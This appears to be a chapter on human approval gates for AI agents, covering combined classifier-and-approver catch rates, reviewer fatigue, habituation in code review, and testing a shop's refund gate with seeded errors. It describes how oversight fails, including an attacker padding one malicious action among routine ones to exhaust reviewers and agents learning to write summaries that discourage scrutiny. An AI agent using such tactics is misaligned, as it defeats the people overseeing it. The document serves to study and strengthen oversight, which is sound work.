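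Let *c* be the catch rate of the automatic check, and *h* the share of its misses that the person stops. The combined catch rate is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The calculation of whether a gate is worth having uses the same *h*. Using the testers' overall rate of 14%, instead of their 5% rate on the classifier's misses, would overstate the gate's value by a factor of about 2.6.

In this experiment, the testers' low overall catch rate mattered more than the overlap between their misses and the classifier's. If the errors had been independent, the combined catch rate would have risen by less than two percentage points. The overlap could matter much more with better reviewers. Suppose a careful approver catches 70% of all dangerous commands. If the approver also catches 70% of the commands the classifier misses, the combined rate is about 97%. If the approver catches only a quarter of them, because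 both tend to miss the same commands, the combined rate is about 92%, and more than twice as many dangerous commands get through.

Two checks that use the same evidence tend to miss the same things. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which is harmless in one project and dangerous in another, depending on how the project's files define those steps. Neither a person nor a classifier can tell the two projects apart from the command alone. The paper's system, CAPER, runs each command first, then has a model judge its observed effects against the user's request. In a test that paired dangerous tasks with closely matched harmless ones, CAPER blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

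A person therefore adds most where the automatic check is weak. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with people who had commented on instruction files for agents. Among the 1,912 concerns people had raised, the AI reviewers found at most 5% to 7% of those they could verify, such as outdated facts, and the best of the three found 2.2% of those that depended most on judgment. The comparison favours people because it leaves out anything only the AI reviewers noticed, but it shows how little two reviewers' findings can overlap. Even a second model can help. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted errors in research papers and found that language models differed surprisingly in which ones they caught.

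When the shop's agent requests a refund, the classifier could check whether the command stays within the agent's instructions, while the approver compares the amount with the order record and looks at the customer's photograph of the broken lamp. If both rely only on the agent's request, the approver is likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

### How asking more often can lower safety

If reviewers tire, each unnecessary request makes them less likely to catch the next dangerous one. Turan (2026) modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He or she labelled 125 agent actions by hand, most of them hard cases, and had a language model score each for risk. A simulated guard then sent every action above a given risk score to a simulated reviewer and let the others run.

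The reviewer is perfect at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews, *C*. After *ℓ* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, for example, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

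Suppose the shop's loop proposes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. If the approver sees all 100, the formula gives an average catch rate of about 56%, so four or five dangerous actions get through. Now suppose the approver sees only the 25 actions with the highest risk scores, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the other 75 run without review. The approver catches all eight, so only two get through. Sending the approver fewer requests is safer here as long as the risk score misses no more than four of the ten dangerous actions.

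In Turan's simulation, the safest policy sent between 64% and 72% of the actions to the reviewer, depending on *C*. At *C* = 25, it let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. These percentages don't apply to an ordinary loop, because Turan counted two-thirds of the actions as dangerous.

The model also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 routine actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100.

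The model uses no human data. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, which makes it possible for extra requests to do harm, and states that only a study of real reviewers could show whether the result holds outside the model. The approver's initial detection rate also looks far too optimistic compared with Anthropic's experiment, in which testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If the shop's approver started at 17% and fell to 5% after 50 requests, about nine of the ten dangerous actions would get through under either policy, so reducing the number of requests helps only if the approver can recognize a dangerous one when fresh.

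### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best long-term record of a growing review load is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the work of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

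The company coped mainly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each approval without comment tended to cover more code.

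Measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the company had abruptly started merging many changes that broke its product, it would probably have had to undo more of them.

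But a merge rate can stay flat while reviewers miss more bad changes. Suppose ten of 100 changes are bad and reviewers stop all of them, so that the company merges 90. A year later, 40 of 200 changes are bad and reviewers stop half of them. The company merges 180, which is still 90%, but 20 of those are bad. The number of reversals would rise only if somebody noticed the faults and undid the changes instead of repairing them. Reversals also exclude code that works but is hard to maintain.

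The data on repairs are mixed. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-labelled change than their general level of activity would explain.

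Overall waiting times were misleading too. They fell because more changes skipped careful review. At the worst point in 2025, a tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that figure then fell. Among those that received a reviewer's comment, however, a tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

This evidence comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets, but review effort has also fallen elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organizations, people wrote fewer review comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the change showed traces of AI. Longer changes could explain part of that fall.

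*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late reviews by the same 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in open-source projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

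Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that a reviewer with well-founded trust would keep inspecting as closely as before. This argument is not decisive, because better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it does not measure reading time.

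### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people start to approve by habit when an agent produces more steps than they can follow, and that they gradually lose the skill to judge the work as they do less of it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the operator of a reliable machine is least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

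The claim about habitual approval fits Anthropic's experiment and the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company. The position paper reports no new experiment, however. Its evidence for a loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI use, including essay writing, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the user must keep in mind.

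Several of their remedies would suit the shop. An approver could write down the refund that seems right before seeing the agent's figure, so that the figure doesn't become the starting point. Developers could fix one bug a week without the agent to stay familiar with the payment code. The person who approves a change should not benefit from approving it, for example through a bonus for the number of fixes released. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to check whether overseers still catch them.

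### Measuring a human gate

A team can estimate reviewers' catch rate by placing known faults, called seeded errors, in the review stream and measuring the share that reviewers stop. *EduPanel* (2026) used seeded errors with experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the seeded errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). A team should therefore measure what reviewers decide, since a reviewer can have doubts about a refund and still approve it.

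The shop could test its refund gate in five steps.

1. Choose faults that the automatic checks pass. A refund of ten times the price is a poor seed if a script would have blocked it before the approver saw it. In Anthropic's experiment, including such faults would have put the testers' catch rate near 14% instead of 5%.

2. Vary the difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that most of the AI reviewers it tested caught more errors as the errors became more blatant, and people probably do too. Some seeds should have something missing. The errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* included deleted text, such as the explanation of how a study had calculated its main measure. The shop could remove the evidence that the customer returned the lamp.

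3. Make the seeds harmless. The program that issues refunds keeps a hidden list of seeded requests and never pays them, whatever the approver decides. The shop should test this with a small amount first.

4. Tell approvers that seeds exist, but not when they will appear. The program reveals each seed as soon as the approver has decided, so a missed one also serves as training. If seeds are too common, approvers will look for them and the measured rate will be too high.

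5. Spread the seeds through the day, including the end of long sessions, and record how many requests the approver had already decided.

Suppose that over four weeks the approvers reject 14 of 20 seeded refunds. Their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. If they rejected 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%. A small shop can't seed 100 refunds a month without approvers noticing, so it may have to combine results from several months in which the gate and the workload stayed the same.

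An approver who rejected everything would catch every seed, so the shop also needs a second person to check a sample of the rejected real requests and count how many should have been approved.

Seeds are scarce, so the shop also needs measures that it can read every day.

| Measure | What the shop records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds from opening a request to deciding, beside the amount of material to read | A clear screen allows quick and correct decisions, and an open window does not prove that anyone is reading |
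| Override rate | Share of real requests that the approver rejects or changes | It falls if the agent improves, and also if the approver stops reading |
| Queue age | Age of the oldest undecided request, and the share that skipped review | The queue gets shorter if requests bypass the approver |
| Load | Number of decisions each approver has made that day | Ten difficult refunds may be more tiring than fifty simple ones |

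Reviewers' speed and confidence can't replace planted errors as a test of their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

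Approvers need a daily limit on decisions, and the seeds can help set it. Suppose approvers caught nine of the ten seeds in their first 15 decisions of the day, but only five of the ten that came later. The difference could be chance, but a limit of 15 would be easy to try. The 50 prompts in Anthropic's figure would not be a safe limit, because its testers were already missing most of the dangerous commands long before that point.

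The shop must also decide what happens when requests exceed the limit. If the agent requests 40 refunds a day and two approvers handle 15 each, the backlog grows by ten a day. After two working weeks, 100 requests are waiting, which is more than three days' work. The loop should stop creating refund requests once the queue reaches a set length. If it approved the surplus automatically, bad refunds could get through whenever an attacker or a busy week filled the queue.

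### What to do when the catch rate falls

Suppose that in the next four weeks the approvers catch only eight of 20 seeds. Their catch rate has fallen from 70% to 40%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. The shop should make easy changes at once, such as halving the daily limit and asking a second person to approve large refunds, and plant more seeds before making changes that take more work.

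The missed seeds may point to the cause. If most of them had the right amount but the wrong recipient, the problem may be a screen that shows the recipient's name in small print or not at all, rather than tired approvers. A second approver with the same screen would probably miss the same seeds. The best fix is a script that compares the recipient with the order record, because it applies the same check to every request. If the missed seeds have nothing in common except that they came late in the day, the workload is the more likely cause.

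Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals from one person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, rotating them or retraining them when they miss seeds. Neither group tested how well these measures restore the catch rate, so the shop should make one change at a time and measure the rate again after each.

The shop also needs to look back at the refunds it approved. Suppose the approvers rejected six real refunds that were wrong during the bad month. At a catch rate of 40%, about 15 wrong refunds had reached them, so about nine went out. At 70%, only two or three would have gone out. The estimate depends on how closely the seeds resemble real mistakes, but it gives the shop an idea of how many wrong payments to look for in that month's approvals.

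Managers will be tempted to rank employees by the same figures. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people work towards it. An approver whose pay depended on catching seeds might learn to recognize them by an accidental feature, such as a round amount, and check everything else less carefully. The shop can avoid some of this by reporting results for the gate as a whole and using individual results only to adjust the workload.

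If the catch rate stays low, the shop has to decide whether to keep the gate. On its earlier figures, an approval costs €1.50 and a perfect approver would save an average of €5 each time, so the gate pays for itself only if approvers catch more than 30% of the wrong refunds that reach them. The first month's interval, from 46% to 88%, was well above 30%. The second month's runs from about 19% to 64%, so the gate may be costing more than it saves. Until it has results from another month of seeds, the shop could limit the agent's refund requests to €50 in the payment program and have staff issue larger refunds themselves from the order record.
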